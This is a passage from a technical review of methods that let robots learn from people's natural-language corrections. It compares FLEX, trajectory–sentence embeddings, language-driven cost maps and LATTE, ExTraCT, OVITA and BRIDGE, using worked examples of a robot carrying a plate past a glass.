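The researchers first tested FLEX on a robot crossing a 9-by-9 grid. In the kitchen version, the person says "Don't burn yourself on the stove" and also wants the robot to avoid a kettle, but doesn't care about a fridge. The robot's starting features varied, so it needed to make different edits. For example, if it started with distances to the goal and the fridge, it had to add distance to the stove, widen that feature to all heat sources and remove the fridge feature.

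Of the three comparison methods, ALGAE only adds features, another starts with a long list and only removes features, and the third prompts the language model once for a complete new list. All three learned the weights from simulated expert demonstrations. The scores use the same 0-to-1 scale as before.

| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Removal only | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
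| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add, generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add, mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask, generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers designed some scenarios around edits that ALGAE and the removal-only method cannot make, so both methods were bound to struggle there. The single prompt is a fairer comparison because it could in principle make any edit. It nearly matched FLEX in one of the harder scenarios but scored only 0.64 when it only had to add the stove. Dividing the work into three specific questions evidently made the language model more reliable.

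In 105 separate trials of each operation, ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6%, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors are independent, about 17% of corrections would involve at least one wrong edit. FLEX's high scores suggest that many such errors do little damage, at least on a small grid.

Errors could matter more over a series of corrections, so the researchers also tested sequences of five with a simulated arm. In three separate tasks, the arm had to keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from flammable objects, and a bowling ball away from fragile ones. In the coffee sequence, the user first mistakenly thinks the bowl matters and says "Go near the bowl". Next, a laptop appears and the user asks the robot not to spill on it. In the third stage, the bowl is right by the laptop, so going near the bowl conflicts with avoiding the laptop, and the user tells the robot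 to ignore the bowl.

In the fourth stage, a phone overlaps with the laptop. A robot that avoids only the laptop also happens to avoid the phone, so the user is satisfied. In the fifth stage the laptop is gone, and the same robot would carry coffee over the phone because its features were already too narrow. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and performed well in all five stages. The other methods needed more corrections, and their performance got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

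Twelve people, five with little or no experience of robots, each used FLEX, ALGAE and the removal-only method. They watched the robot's current trajectory and the intended one in simulation, then typed corrections in their own words. On seven-point scales, they rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They rated FLEX significantly higher than the removal-only method only for understanding their intent (p = 0.031). FLEX also had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences were not significant.

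The researchers kept participants away from the physical arm because some of the comparison methods made it move erratically. They later combined the participants' corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. This shows that FLEX can interpret ordinary wording, but not how much work users would have to do if they provided the demonstrations themselves.

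### Corrections about how much

The researchers point out that the correction "Stay even further away from the laptop" breaks FLEX's assumption that corrections show which features matter but not how much. The robot already has a suitable feature, so ADD, GENERALIZE and MASK have nothing to change. With the same features and demonstrations, the program computes the same weights, and the robot repeats the trajectory the person just corrected.

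"Slower near the glass" has the same problem in the plate example, because the robot already has a feature for speed. FLEX would need a new demonstration to lower that feature's weight from 0, whereas the regression in the previous section lowered it using only the sentence. FLEX doesn't even learn the direction of a preference from the words. "Go near the bowl" and "stay away from the bowl" both call for a feature about the bowl, and only the demonstrations determine whether its weight is positive or negative.

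A larger weight may not be enough for "even further away" either. FLEX's prompt includes sample code for a distance feature on the arm, which penalizes the gripper only when it is within 0.4 of the object, so all greater distances score equally well. If the laptop feature works the same way and the robot already stays 0.4 away, no increase in the weight will make it stay 0.6 away. The program would have to change the 0.4 in the feature's code. An amount can therefore be set in a feature's definition as well as in its weight, so separating "which" from "how much" is harder than FLEX assumes.

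The assumption does help by preventing FLEX from treating a polite request as a weak preference or exaggerating a weight because someone sounded annoyed. Masked IRL, another method that combines language with demonstrations, also uses language mainly to identify what is relevant. But a robot could use the same sentence first to check whether a feature is missing and then to adjust its weight if the person has asked for more or less. The researchers suggest relaxing the assumption in future work.

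### Unusual preferences

All these edits rely on a language model's predictions of what people normally want. Suppose a user on a video call says "keep away from the laptop" because they don't want the arm in the picture. GENERALIZE would probably treat this as a concern about spills, so the robot would avoid the phone as well, but it might still pass through the camera's view at a distance. The user needs a feature for whether the arm is visible to the camera, which they didn't mention.

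According to its paper, FLEX handles widely shared preferences well but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. The user study didn't test such cases, since it assigned participants conventional goals such as keeping coffee away from electronics. ALGAE has the same weakness, because its language model has to infer the reason for a demonstration without an explanation from the user.

One solution is to ask. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, extend LGA to preferences that the user hasn't stated. Suppose the instruction is "throw away the can", and in the demonstrations the robot walks over a shirt on the floor but around a drill. The language model lists preferences that could explain the difference, such as avoiding electronics, and gives each a probability p. The program then computes the entropy of these probabilities, which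 measures how uncertain the language model is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If H is above 1, the program asks the user. With natural logarithms, three equally likely explanations give H = 1.10, so it asks. Probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% give 0.64, so it accepts the most likely explanation.

In a study with 12 people on tasks that depended on personal preferences, such as a favourite food, robots trained with the participants' answers succeeded more often than robots trained on the language model's best guess. Participants also found describing a preference less frustrating and less effort than editing a list of features.

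However, the program asks only when the language model is uncertain. For the user on the video call, the model would probably be confident but wrong that the problem was spilled coffee. Peng and colleagues note that text from the internet doesn't represent the preferences of people around the world, so confident mistakes may be more common for some groups than for others.

A robot could also show people its features. FLEX's features have readable names, so a user who complained about the laptop and then saw "distance from electronic objects" could object before the robot acted on it. One version of LGA already lets people correct the language model's list. Participants in the FLEX study saw only the robot's movements, which can look right even when the features are wrong, as in the fourth stage of the coffee sequence.

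## Placing trajectories and comparative phrases in one embedding

FLEX needs a language model to name each new feature and write code for it. Yang and colleagues don't use named features when the robot learns a person's reward. One neural network turns a trajectory into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and another turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Training makes a phrase such as "move slower" correspond to a direction that should lead from any trajectory's embedding towards those of slower trajectories. The robot can use this direction either to find a better trajectory or to learn a reward. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method, mainly by choosing more carefully which trajectories the person sees.

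### Training on descriptions

Each training example contains two trajectories, τA and τB, and a sentence describing how τB differs from τA. Because the sentence does not express a preference for either trajectory, one dataset can serve users with opposite tastes, and a program can write the sentences.

The researchers built two such datasets in simulation. In Robosuite, an arm picks up a cube near a bottle, and in Meta-World, an arm pushes a button. To get varied behaviour, they trained policies on rewards with random weights and recorded trajectories of 500 steps each. A program then measured a few features of every trajectory, such as the arm's height, speed and distance from the cube, and matched each pair of trajectories with sentences describing whether each feature increased or decreased. The sentences came from hand-written lists, which GPT-3.5 expanded with paraphrases. The researchers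 made a third dataset with a real arm in front of a kitchen set.

| Training / validation / test | Robosuite | Meta-World | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 359 / 44 / 45 | 260 / 32 / 32 | 192 / 64 / 65 |
| Sentences | 480 / 74 / 75 | 492 / 84 / 84 | 297 / 99 / 100 |

These are small collections, but pairing makes them go further. The 359 training trajectories in Robosuite form 64,261 pairs.

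The networks don't take the measured features as input, so people could watch pairs of trajectories and write the descriptions instead of the program. The choice of features still limits what the system can learn, because the sentences describe only those features. For example, none of the original sentences restricts a change of speed to the area around an object, so a robot would need additional descriptions to learn "slower near the glass". The worked example below assumes that the training data includes them.

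### Aligning trajectories with sentences

The trajectory encoder is a network that turns each step, including the camera image and the motor command, into a vector. The embedding φ of the whole trajectory is the average of these vectors, as a diagram in Bıyık's lecture *Learning from Human Feedback* shows. An average can distinguish a trajectory that is slow near the glass from one that is slow elsewhere, since each image shows where the arm is. But it discards the order of the steps and gives brief events little weight. A near miss that lasts 5 of 500 steps makes up only 1% of the average, even if it is the only thing the person noticed.

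For sentences, the researchers use T5, a language network already trained on a large body of text, and write ψ for its output. The training then minimizes an alignment loss:

L_align = −log σ(ψ·(φB − φA)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The product ψ·(φB − φA) is large when the change from τA to τB points in the same direction as the sentence's embedding. The function σ converts the product into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the sentence matches this pair. A product of 0 gives a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69, so any smaller loss means the encoders have the direction right.

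Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions. The phrase "slower near the glass" has ψ = (−0.8, 0.6), and trajectory A from the plate example has φA = (0.5, 0.1). The other three trajectories compare with A as follows.

| Trajectory | Embedding φ | φ − φA | ψ·(φ − φA) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (−0.2, 0.5) | (−0.7, 0.4) | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| C | (0.6, −0.3) | (0.1, −0.4) | −0.32 | 0.87 |
| D | (−0.5, 0.1) | (−1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 | 0.37 |

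B and D correctly get the same product because both pass the glass at a speed of 0.3. C passes it at the same speed as A, so a perfect encoder would give C a product of 0. The negative value means this encoder wrongly treats C as faster near the glass. The training data wouldn't include the sentence with A and C, because the sentence doesn't describe them. The encoders learn what a sentence rules out by training on other pairs that come with the opposite sentence.

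The alignment loss has a loophole. Doubling the length of every vector raises the product for B from 0.80 to 3.20 and cuts the loss from 0.37 to 0.04, although no direction has improved. The researchers therefore add a penalty on length:

L_norm = a × [max(‖φA‖ − 1, 0) + max(‖φB‖ − 1, 0)] + b × (‖ψ‖ − 1)²

Here ‖φ‖ is the length of an embedding. Trajectory embeddings may have any length up to 1 without penalty, while sentence embeddings should have a length close to 1. Hirota and colleagues set a to 1 and b to 0.1 in the simulations. If the embeddings stay within these limits, the product can't exceed 2 and the loss can't fall below 0.13.

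The penalty also gives all phrase embeddings about the same length, so "a tiny bit slower" and "much slower" can differ only in direction. Training doesn't push the encoders to separate them, because a pair comes with "move slower" whether the second trajectory is slightly or much slower. Kwon and colleagues cite the method as evidence that comparative language conveys the direction of a change, and they have the person also supply the amount and timing.

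An earlier version of the method, described in *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback* (Tien, Yang and colleagues, 2024), trained a second network to reconstruct each trajectory from its embedding, which encouraged the embedding to retain as much about the trajectory as possible. Yang and colleagues replaced this safeguard with the length penalty, so training no longer encourages their encoder to retain anything that the sentences don't mention. If no description mentions tilt, a level plate and a tilted one may get nearly the same embedding. The robot would then be unable to learn from "keep the plate level", just like a robot whose feature list lacks tilt, but the gap is harder to spot because there is no list to read.

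The researchers first freeze T5 and train only the trajectory encoder, then train both together. Because T5 is pretrained, they don't have to train a sentence encoder from scratch, which would require far more varied examples than a few hundred sentences. Freezing T5 at first presumably preserves what it learned about language in pretraining while the trajectory embeddings are still close to random.

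### How often the direction is right

The researchers tested the encoders on trajectories and sentences held out of training, measuring how often ψ·(φB − φA) was positive. Random guessing would succeed half the time.

| | Robosuite | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| Both encoders trained | 84.9% | 82.9% |
| T5 frozen throughout | 76.3% | 73.4% |

Even the better version gets the direction wrong for roughly one description in six, which is a high error rate when an error means treating "slower" as "faster". Some of the errors may be harmless, since the test includes pairs that differ only slightly. But the test is easier than real use in one respect, because its sentences come from the same lists of paraphrases as the training sentences.

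Training T5 probably helps so much because text encoders place opposite requests close together. In *ExTraCT*, Yow, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared sentences using an encoder built to measure similarity of meaning. "Stay further away from the Egyptian cat" had a similarity of 0.91 with "Stay closer to the Egyptian cat", but only 0.90 with "Walk a lot further away from the Egyptian cat". In the tests of *Sentence Smith* (2025), replacing a word with its antonym misled embedding models in 31% of cases. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces such problems to the way encoders learn a word's meaning from the words around it. This would affect "closer" and "further", which occur in much the same contexts.

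This closeness makes alignment difficult. Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.91 are only about 24 degrees apart, but the same change in the trajectory must have a positive dot product with one and a negative dot product with the other. At best, the two products are +0.21 and −0.21 times the length of the change. If training makes the two phrase vectors point in opposite directions, the products can be +1 and −1 times that length, which leaves much more room for error. Some Meta-World sentences, such as "Don't go up, instead go down", are especially difficult because the opposite request uses the same words in a different order.

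This explanation is still a conjecture, because none of these three papers tested the encoders of Yang and colleagues, and a version of T5 made for comparing sentences did best in *Sentence Smith*. It does fit the improvement of roughly nine percentage points from training T5.

### Searching for a better trajectory

The simplest way to use the embeddings is to look for a real trajectory that differs from the current one in the way the person asked. The robot shows a trajectory with embedding φ₀, receives a phrase, and picks from a stored set the trajectory with the highest value of

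ψ·(φ′ − φ₀) / (‖φ′‖ × ‖φ₀‖)

The person then comments on the new trajectory, and the process repeats. A planner or reinforcement learning could search beyond the stored set, but that would take more computation.

After "slower near the glass", the formula scores C at −0.94, B at 2.91 and D at 3.08, so the robot switches to D, which is slow for the whole trip. B and D fit the phrase equally well, and D wins only because its embedding is slightly shorter. A true cosine similarity, which is what Yang and colleagues call the formula, would divide by the lengths of ψ and of the change φ′ − φ₀. It would score B at 0.99 and D at 0.80, because almost all of the change from A to B is in the phrase's direction, while the change from A to D includes something the person didn't ask for.

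Next, the person says "arrive sooner", with ψ′ = (0.6, 0.8). Measured from D, the formula gives 2.31 for A, 1.82 for B and 0.99 for C. The robot goes back to A, which arrives soonest, and the person has to ask it again to slow down near the glass. Because each search uses only the latest phrase, the robot can alternate between A and D forever and never find B, which is slower near the glass than A and arrives sooner than D.

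The researchers observed such loops in simulation. In each of 100 runs, a simulated user gave 15 comments. It compared the current trajectory with the best one, and the more changing a feature would improve the reward, the more likely the user was to mention it. In the plate example, a user following this rule after A would mention speed near the glass with a probability of 48%, clearance with 29% and promptness with 24%. The trajectories improved consistently in both environments but stayed below the optimum, and the researchers attribute the gap to loops between good trajectories. The simulated user also couldn't express satisfaction, so it would ask for a change even after the best trajectory, which may have contributed to the gap.

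Following only the latest phrase carries another risk: each step could improve one feature at the expense of others, so that the reward falls. Tien and colleagues looked for this in an earlier simulation and didn't find it, but they suspected this was because their set of trajectories was small. The plate example contains such a case. The first request leads from A to D, which slightly lowers the reward under the person's true weights, from 0.1 to 0.

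Ten people then tried the search with a real robot arm. The arm had to take a spoon from a hook on the wall without passing over a pan on the stove. Participants started with a poor trajectory and typed requests such as "avoid the pan better" until they were satisfied or had given ten. The robot chose from 32 recorded trajectories. Participants consistently gave positive ratings to the experience and to how fast the robot adapted, but the distribution of the number of requests they needed had two peaks. The researchers suggest that the 32 trajectories may not have included what some participants wanted. Loops could also have produced this pattern, since a person caught in one would keep making requests.

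This study had no comparison condition, so the ratings can't show whether the search worked better than, say, letting people browse the 32 trajectories. But people could steer the arm with their own words after the encoders had trained on descriptions written by a program.

### Learning a reward from an imagined trajectory

To avoid loops, the robot has to remember earlier requests, which it can do by learning a reward from all of them. Yang and colleagues' second use of the embeddings does this with the Bradley–Terry model. The model needs two trajectories, but the person has seen only one, so the program makes up the other. If the person watches a trajectory with embedding φ and says a phrase with embedding ψ, the program assumes that they would prefer an imagined trajectory at

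φ̂ = φ + ψ

For A and "slower near the glass", the imagined point is (0.5 − 0.8, 0.1 + 0.6) = (−0.3, 0.7), which is close to B at (−0.2, 0.5). The program never has to work out what motion the point represents, because the reward function r takes embeddings as its input. The researchers use a neural network for r. The probability that the person prefers the imagined trajectory is

P(φ̂ preferred to φ) = σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ))

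After n comments, the explicit loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L_explicit = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(φᵢ + ψᵢ) − r(φᵢ))

Minimizing it raises the reward of each imagined trajectory relative to the trajectory that the person saw.

A simple version of this stops the robot from looping between A and D. The reward is linear, r(φ) = ξ·φ, with ξ starting at (0, 0), and the program takes one gradient step of size 1 after each sentence. "Slower near the glass" changes ξ to (−0.4, 0.3), so B and D each score 0.23 and A scores −0.17. If the robot breaks the tie by showing D and the person says "arrive sooner", the second step adds (0.3, 0.4), and ξ becomes (−0.1, 0.7). Now B scores 0.37, D 0.12, A 0.02 and C −0.27. The robot chooses B because the reward still reflects the first request.

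The explicit loss uses only the fact that the person wanted a change in the direction they named. They also chose this request over all the others they could have made. If they ask the robot to move farther from the stove, the researchers reason, then moving farther from the stove probably improves the trajectory more than moving faster or higher would. The program therefore samples k other sentences from its collection, with embeddings ψ̃ⱼ, and adds an implicit loss:

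L_implicit = −(1/k) Σⱼ log σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ + ψ̃ⱼ))

The implicit loss compares two imagined trajectories that the person has not seen. The program averages this loss over all comments and adds it to the explicit loss. Yang and colleagues weight the two losses equally, while Hirota and colleagues make the weight on the implicit loss adjustable.

The sampled sentences can include paraphrases of the person's own request. In Robosuite, if the 629 sentences divide evenly among five features and two directions, about one in ten describes the same change as the request. This should do little harm, because a good encoder gives paraphrases almost the same embedding, so the request and its paraphrase get nearly equal rewards whatever the network has learned.

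A more serious problem, which the implicit loss shares with the pragmatic learner of Sumers and colleagues, is that people may not mention a feature because it is already satisfactory. In the plate example, suppose "arrive sooner" is the only alternative that the program samples after the first request. With both losses, the first step changes ξ to (−1.1, 0.2), which gives D 0.57 and B 0.32. The robot chooses the slow trip because it has inferred that the person cares less about promptness than about speed near the glass. In fact, the person cares about both equally and didn't mention promptness because A was already prompt. Sampling more sentences reduces the error, since the sample would also include "arrive later", which at first moves the reward in the opposite direction. Showing varied trajectories also helps, because the person will then see some that arrive late and complain about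 them.

The researchers tested whether both losses were useful by training rewards with each one alone and with the two combined. In each environment, they ran the experiment three times for each of three simulated users. They measured how well the learned reward predicted the true preferences between pairs of trajectories, and the true reward of the test-set trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest. The combined loss did best on both measures. Hirota and colleagues obtained the same result after adding two more simulated users in Robosuite.

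This supports the implicit loss, but in a favourable setting. The simulated users were built to mention a feature more often when it offered a greater gain, which is close to the assumption behind the loss. People may instead mention whatever is easiest to describe, or whatever they noticed last. Neither ablation used real people, so it is unclear how much the implicit loss would help with them.

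### A linear reward forgets which trajectory the person saw

In the plate example, the reward was linear in the embedding. This makes the calculation easy, but something important drops out:

r(φ + ψ) − r(φ) = ξ·(φ + ψ) − ξ·φ = ξ·ψ

The shown trajectory φ cancels, so the explicit probability is σ(ξ·ψ). It also cancels in the implicit loss, which becomes a comparison of ξ·ψ with ξ·ψ̃. So "slower near the glass" has the same effect on the reward whether the robot has just rushed past the glass or crept past it.

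With such a reward, the program can only count requests. Suppose that "faster" has the opposite embedding to "slower", and that a person says "slower" n₁ times and "faster" n₂ times. The explicit loss is smallest when

σ(ξ·ψ) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂), or ξ·ψ = ln(n₁/n₂)

With twelve requests for "slower" and two for "faster", the best value of ξ·ψ is ln 6 ≈ 1.79. But the counts depend on which trajectories the robot showed. If most were fast, a person with a mild preference for slowness would usually say "slower", and the robot would learn a strong preference. If the person never says "faster", the loss keeps falling as ξ·ψ grows, so there is no best value and the result depends on when training stops. The regression in the section on reward weights had the opposite fault, since repeated mild requests never moved its estimate beyond −0.5.

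A linear reward also can't represent that the robot is already slow enough. Suppose the person says "slower" after A and later "faster" after a trajectory that crawls past the glass. They evidently want a speed in between, but the two requests cancel in the linear reward, giving ξ·ψ = 0, so speed has no effect on the reward.

A neural-network reward can do better, because φ no longer has to cancel. Let s = φ·ψ measure how slowly a trajectory passes the glass, according to its embedding. A has s = −0.34, so "slower" means that the person prefers s = 0.66 to s = −0.34. If the crawling trajectory has s = 0.9, "faster" means that they prefer s = −0.1 to s = 0.9. A reward that peaks at s = 0.3 agrees with both requests, and it would favor B, at 0.46, over A. However, the network can learn the peak only if the person corrects both trajectories that are too fast and trajectories that are too slow.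 If they are satisfied with B's speed and say nothing more about it, their satisfaction doesn't affect either loss.

The simulations couldn't show how much this matters, because every simulated user's reward was linear in the hand-made features. Such a reward always favors more of a feature or always favors less, never a medium amount. A real user might well want the arm to pass a glass at a moderate distance, close enough to be quick but far enough to be safe.

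Linear rewards are common enough for the cancellation to matter in practice. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), for example, the reward is the product of a trajectory's embedding and a T5 embedding of the task. The cancellation occurs when the second trajectory is represented as the first one plus a phrase. It doesn't occur with ordinary pairwise labels, because the two trajectories have different embeddings.

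Hirota and colleagues also assume a linear reward when they choose which trajectory to show, but they use a different model of the user, in which a phrase is more probable the better it aligns with the difference between the shown trajectory and the user's favourite. If B is the favourite, "slower near the glass" fits well after A, where the product is 0.80, but not after B, where it is 0. When a person stops asking for less speed and starts talking about something else, this model can learn from the change. They use it to select trajectories, and their main method still trains the final neural-network reward with the explicit and implicit losses.

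### Imagined trajectories that no robot can perform

The imagined point φ + ψ may not correspond to anything the robot can do. The length penalty makes this likely, because it keeps the embeddings of real trajectories to a length of 1 or less, while every phrase moves the point by about 1. For A, the imagined point has a length of 0.76, which is within the limit. But if the person watches B and asks for still less speed, the imagined point is (−1.0, 1.1), whose length of 1.49 is more than any trajectory that satisfies the penalty can have.

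The program can still compute a reward at a point far from any real trajectory. If the reward is linear, learning from that point also changes the rewards of real trajectories, because the slope is the same everywhere. A neural network could instead satisfy the explicit loss by giving the distant point a high reward while leaving the rewards of real trajectories almost unchanged. Training on the person's request would then reduce the loss without changing what the robot does. Searching for a trajectory avoids this problem because it considers only recorded motions.

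An imagined point can also lie within the limit and still be impossible. The phrases "slower near the glass" and "arrive sooner" are at right angles in the example, so adding the first to A gives an imagined trajectory that slows down near the glass but arrives as early as A. None of the real candidates does this. B's promptness is 0.2 lower than A's, and D's is 0.6 lower.

Almost anyone who dislikes speed near the glass would prefer the imagined trajectory to A, because it improves on A without making anything else worse. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much delay the person would accept. Someone who would wait a minute and someone who wouldn't wait a second could both say "slower near the glass", and the explicit loss would be the same for both. A pairwise label for B over A would distinguish them, since B arrives later. With phrases alone, the robot learns about the trade-off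 only if it shows a late trajectory and the person objects.

### Objects missing from the training data

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model can handle feedback only about objects that appeared in the training data. T5's pretraining text certainly included the word "vase", so T5 will produce an embedding for "stay away from the vase". But if no training pair differed in distance from a vase, and no sentence described such a difference, training has not linked the word to that distance in the trajectory encoder.

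Responding to a sentence the system doesn't understand may be worse than not responding. The length penalty pushes the embeddings of all sentences, including these, towards a length of 1, so an embedding's length doesn't show whether its direction is meaningful. The kitchen arm's training sentences were about its speed, the pan and the spoon, so "stay away from the vase" would probably be embedded near "stay away from the pan". The robot might then avoid the pan more carefully and carry the spoon into the vase.

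The researchers propose using annotated images to generate descriptions that cover every object in a scene. This would extend the vocabulary, but someone would still have to record trajectories that pass each object at different distances and retrain the encoders. By contrast, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* can add a feature for a new object after one sentence, without retraining any encoder.

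## Changing the motion without learning a reward

Yang and colleagues' embedding search changes a robot's motion without learning a reward, but it can only choose among recorded trajectories. Other methods build a new motion by turning the sentence into extra costs for the planner, a reshaped path, new directions for a joystick, or a change in how a trained network controls the robot. Most keep nothing after the task ends.

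### Extra costs for the planner

Many planners minimize a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, trained a network to turn a sentence into a cost map, which assigns a cost to every place in a camera image taken from above. The network takes the image, the gripper's position and the sentence. It produces one map for position, one for speed, and a mask that selects the places where the new cost applies. The planner then minimizes

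total cost = task cost + safety cost + language cost × mask

The safety cost covers collisions and joint limits. The mask also determines how long the correction lasts. For "go to the left of the bottle", it selects a path to the new goal, and the planner ignores the original goal until the robot gets there. For "go slower" or "stay away from the bottle", it selects the whole image, and the planner keeps the added cost for the rest of the task.

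The researchers trained the network on simulated scenes containing two of four household objects. Their planner got stuck on 6.4% of the test problems. One spoken hint let it solve 81% of these, and a second raised this to 93%. In another test, a sentence was the robot's only information about where to go or how to move. The robot succeeded every time with changes of speed and 95% of the time with "stay away", but only 45% with "left of" and 20% with "behind". A real arm followed 17 of 20 instructions with new wording but only 4 of 10 about objects missing from the training data. If the scene contained two identical objects, the network drew paths to both.

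The training data for "go slower" used a speed map with the same value everywhere. A network trained this way would probably respond to "slower near the glass" by slowing the whole trip. The robot would then follow a trajectory like D, which is worth 0 to the person, less than the 0.1 for the original trajectory A.

Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to learning a reward, because it changes what the planner minimizes. However, the new costs are tied to locations in one image, and the program starts each task with none of them.

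### Reshaped paths

A network can also output the corrected path without a planner. In *Reshaping Robot Trajectories Using Natural Language Commands*, Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues (2022) represent a path as 100 waypoints on a flat map. Their network takes these waypoints, the names and positions of the objects, and a command such as "Stay away from the wine glass", then predicts the new path one waypoint at a time.

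To make each of the 10,000 training examples, the researchers computed an ordinary path, adjusted the weights in a second planner's cost function, and had that planner change the path. The network learned to output only the changed path, so nobody can tell from its output how much the weights changed or apply that change to another task.

The researchers compared this interface with three others in ten interviews. A robot arm carried a wine bottle dangerously close to a tower of crystal glasses, and each participant tried to make the path safer.

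| Interface | Attempts | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1.33 | 100% | 81 s |
| Guiding the arm by hand | 1.78 | 56% | 139 s |
| Drawing a path | 1.89 | 65% | 120 s |
| Programming the weights | 4.00 | 92% | 284 s |

Guiding and drawing often failed because people asked for movements that the arm's joints couldn't perform. Participants found language the easiest and most natural interface, but they rated its predictability at 72, compared with 96 for guiding by hand. Unlike someone guiding the arm, someone who speaks has to wait to see the new path.

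*LATTE* (Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to three dimensions and added a speed to each waypoint, so it could handle commands such as "Go slower when next to the fragile glasses". The researchers generated 100,000 examples by pushing paths towards or away from objects, harder for "very" and more gently for "a bit". A command still didn't determine how much of the path should change, so they let the user choose this with a setting called the locality factor. Ten people judged 8% of the changed trajectories to be worse when they used commands from the training vocabulary, and 24% when they used their own words.

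LATTE's evaluation measured how close its paths were to the correct ones, but a small change in the wrong direction can still leave a path close to the correct one. Yow and colleagues later checked whether each path had moved in the requested direction. On LATTE's own dataset, the network was right for 93% of commands such as "go left", but for only 53% of commands to move closer to an object or farther from it, which is about as good as guessing.

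Their own method, ExTraCT, separates understanding the sentence from changing the path. For each object in the scene, the program writes short descriptions of the possible changes, such as "Move closer to bowl" and "Keep a bigger distance from bowl". A sentence encoder finds the description most similar to the person's words, and the program applies the matching deformation:

new path = old path + w × F

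For a change relative to an object, F pushes every waypoint within 0.3 of the object towards or away from it and leaves the rest unchanged. For "move up", F pushes all the waypoints. ExTraCT moved the path in the right direction for 89% of the commands in LATTE's dataset, compared with 73% for LATTE. In a study with 15 people, participants preferred ExTraCT's result in 85.5% of cases.

The researchers could explain all 27 errors in that study because each failure has a visible cause. Twelve requests, such as "Move below the fridge", had no matching deformation. Ten asked for two changes at once. In the other five, the encoder chose the wrong description, for example matching "Stay further away from the pineapple" to "Stay close to pineapple". The wrong matches stopped when the researchers added the misread phrases to the descriptions. Fixing LATTE would have required retraining it without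 knowing for certain which examples were missing.

However, ExTraCT can make only a few kinds of changes. Its main version has no deformation for speed, so it couldn't slow the plate down, although the researchers added a speed setting for a robot that feeds people. The weight w is also always 1, so "a bit further away" and "a lot further away" produce the same change.

### Waypoints edited by a language model

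Large language models have since removed much of the need for a menu. In *OVITA* (Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a short Python program that edits the position and speed of each waypoint. For "Move closer to the cassette while maintaining a constant speed throughout", the program moves each waypoint a tenth of the way to the cassette and sets all the speeds to 1. An optimizer then looks for a smooth trajectory near the edited one that stays within the workspace, avoids obstacles and respects the speed limit:

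minimize λ₁ × (distance from the edited trajectory)² + λ₂ × (change between neighbouring waypoints)²

The second term covers speeds as well as positions. It could therefore partly undo a sharp slowdown beside a glass, because the optimizer has no information that the person asked for it.

The user sees the old and new trajectories together, with a plain-language explanation of the code and of numbers such as the tenth. Thirty participants tried OVITA on 230 trajectories, gave further feedback where they wanted to, and then rated each other's results. They judged 81.4% of the trajectories correct or somewhat correct. OVITA did significantly better than LATTE and ExTraCT, but it took about 12.3 seconds per request, compared with 3.2 for LATTE and 0.4 for ExTraCT. The researchers used language models from 2024 and warn that these models may misread vague terms such as "relatively slower".

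Twelve seconds is too long if the robot is already passing the glass. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, present BRIDGE, the strongest recent system for changing a motion while the robot carries it out. They designed it for robots that physically assist people, for example by scratching an itch. The language model doesn't write a program. It fills in a short form that lists which part of the motion to change and by what factor, and a fixed formula does the rest. For "Go slower near my arm", the new speed at each waypoint is

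new speed = old speed × [1 + (k − 1) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)]

Here d is the distance to the relevant body joint, σ is 7 centimetres, and k is the factor from the form. If the person doesn't give an amount, k is 0.5 for "slower" and 2 for "faster". Words such as "slightly" and "much" give other values, up to a threefold change.

The same formula would work for a glass. With k = 0.5, the robot moves at 50% of its old speed at the glass, 70% at 7 centimetres away, 93% at 14 and 99% at 21. The rest of the trip hardly changes, so the person gets what they asked for rather than the slow trip of D.

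Suppose A passes the glass at 7 centimetres. One request lowers its speed there from 0.8 to 0.56, and since BRIDGE's changes accumulate, repeating the request lowers it to about 0.4. The delivery also takes longer. If time and speed trade off as they do between A and B, promptness falls from 0.8 to 0.64. Call the result E:

| Trajectory | Speed near the glass | Clearance | Promptness | Reward with starting weights | Reward with the person's weights |
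|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

E is nearly as good for the person as B. Every request here has a visible effect, unlike the repeated polite requests in the earlier regression, and the person can stop when the speed looks right.

BRIDGE also answers each request aloud, either confirming the change or asking what the person meant. In a study with three assistive tasks, 18 older adults changed the robot's position, speed and force by speaking. They rated BRIDGE significantly more interactive and transparent than a version that made the same kinds of changes silently.

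### Sharing control through a joystick

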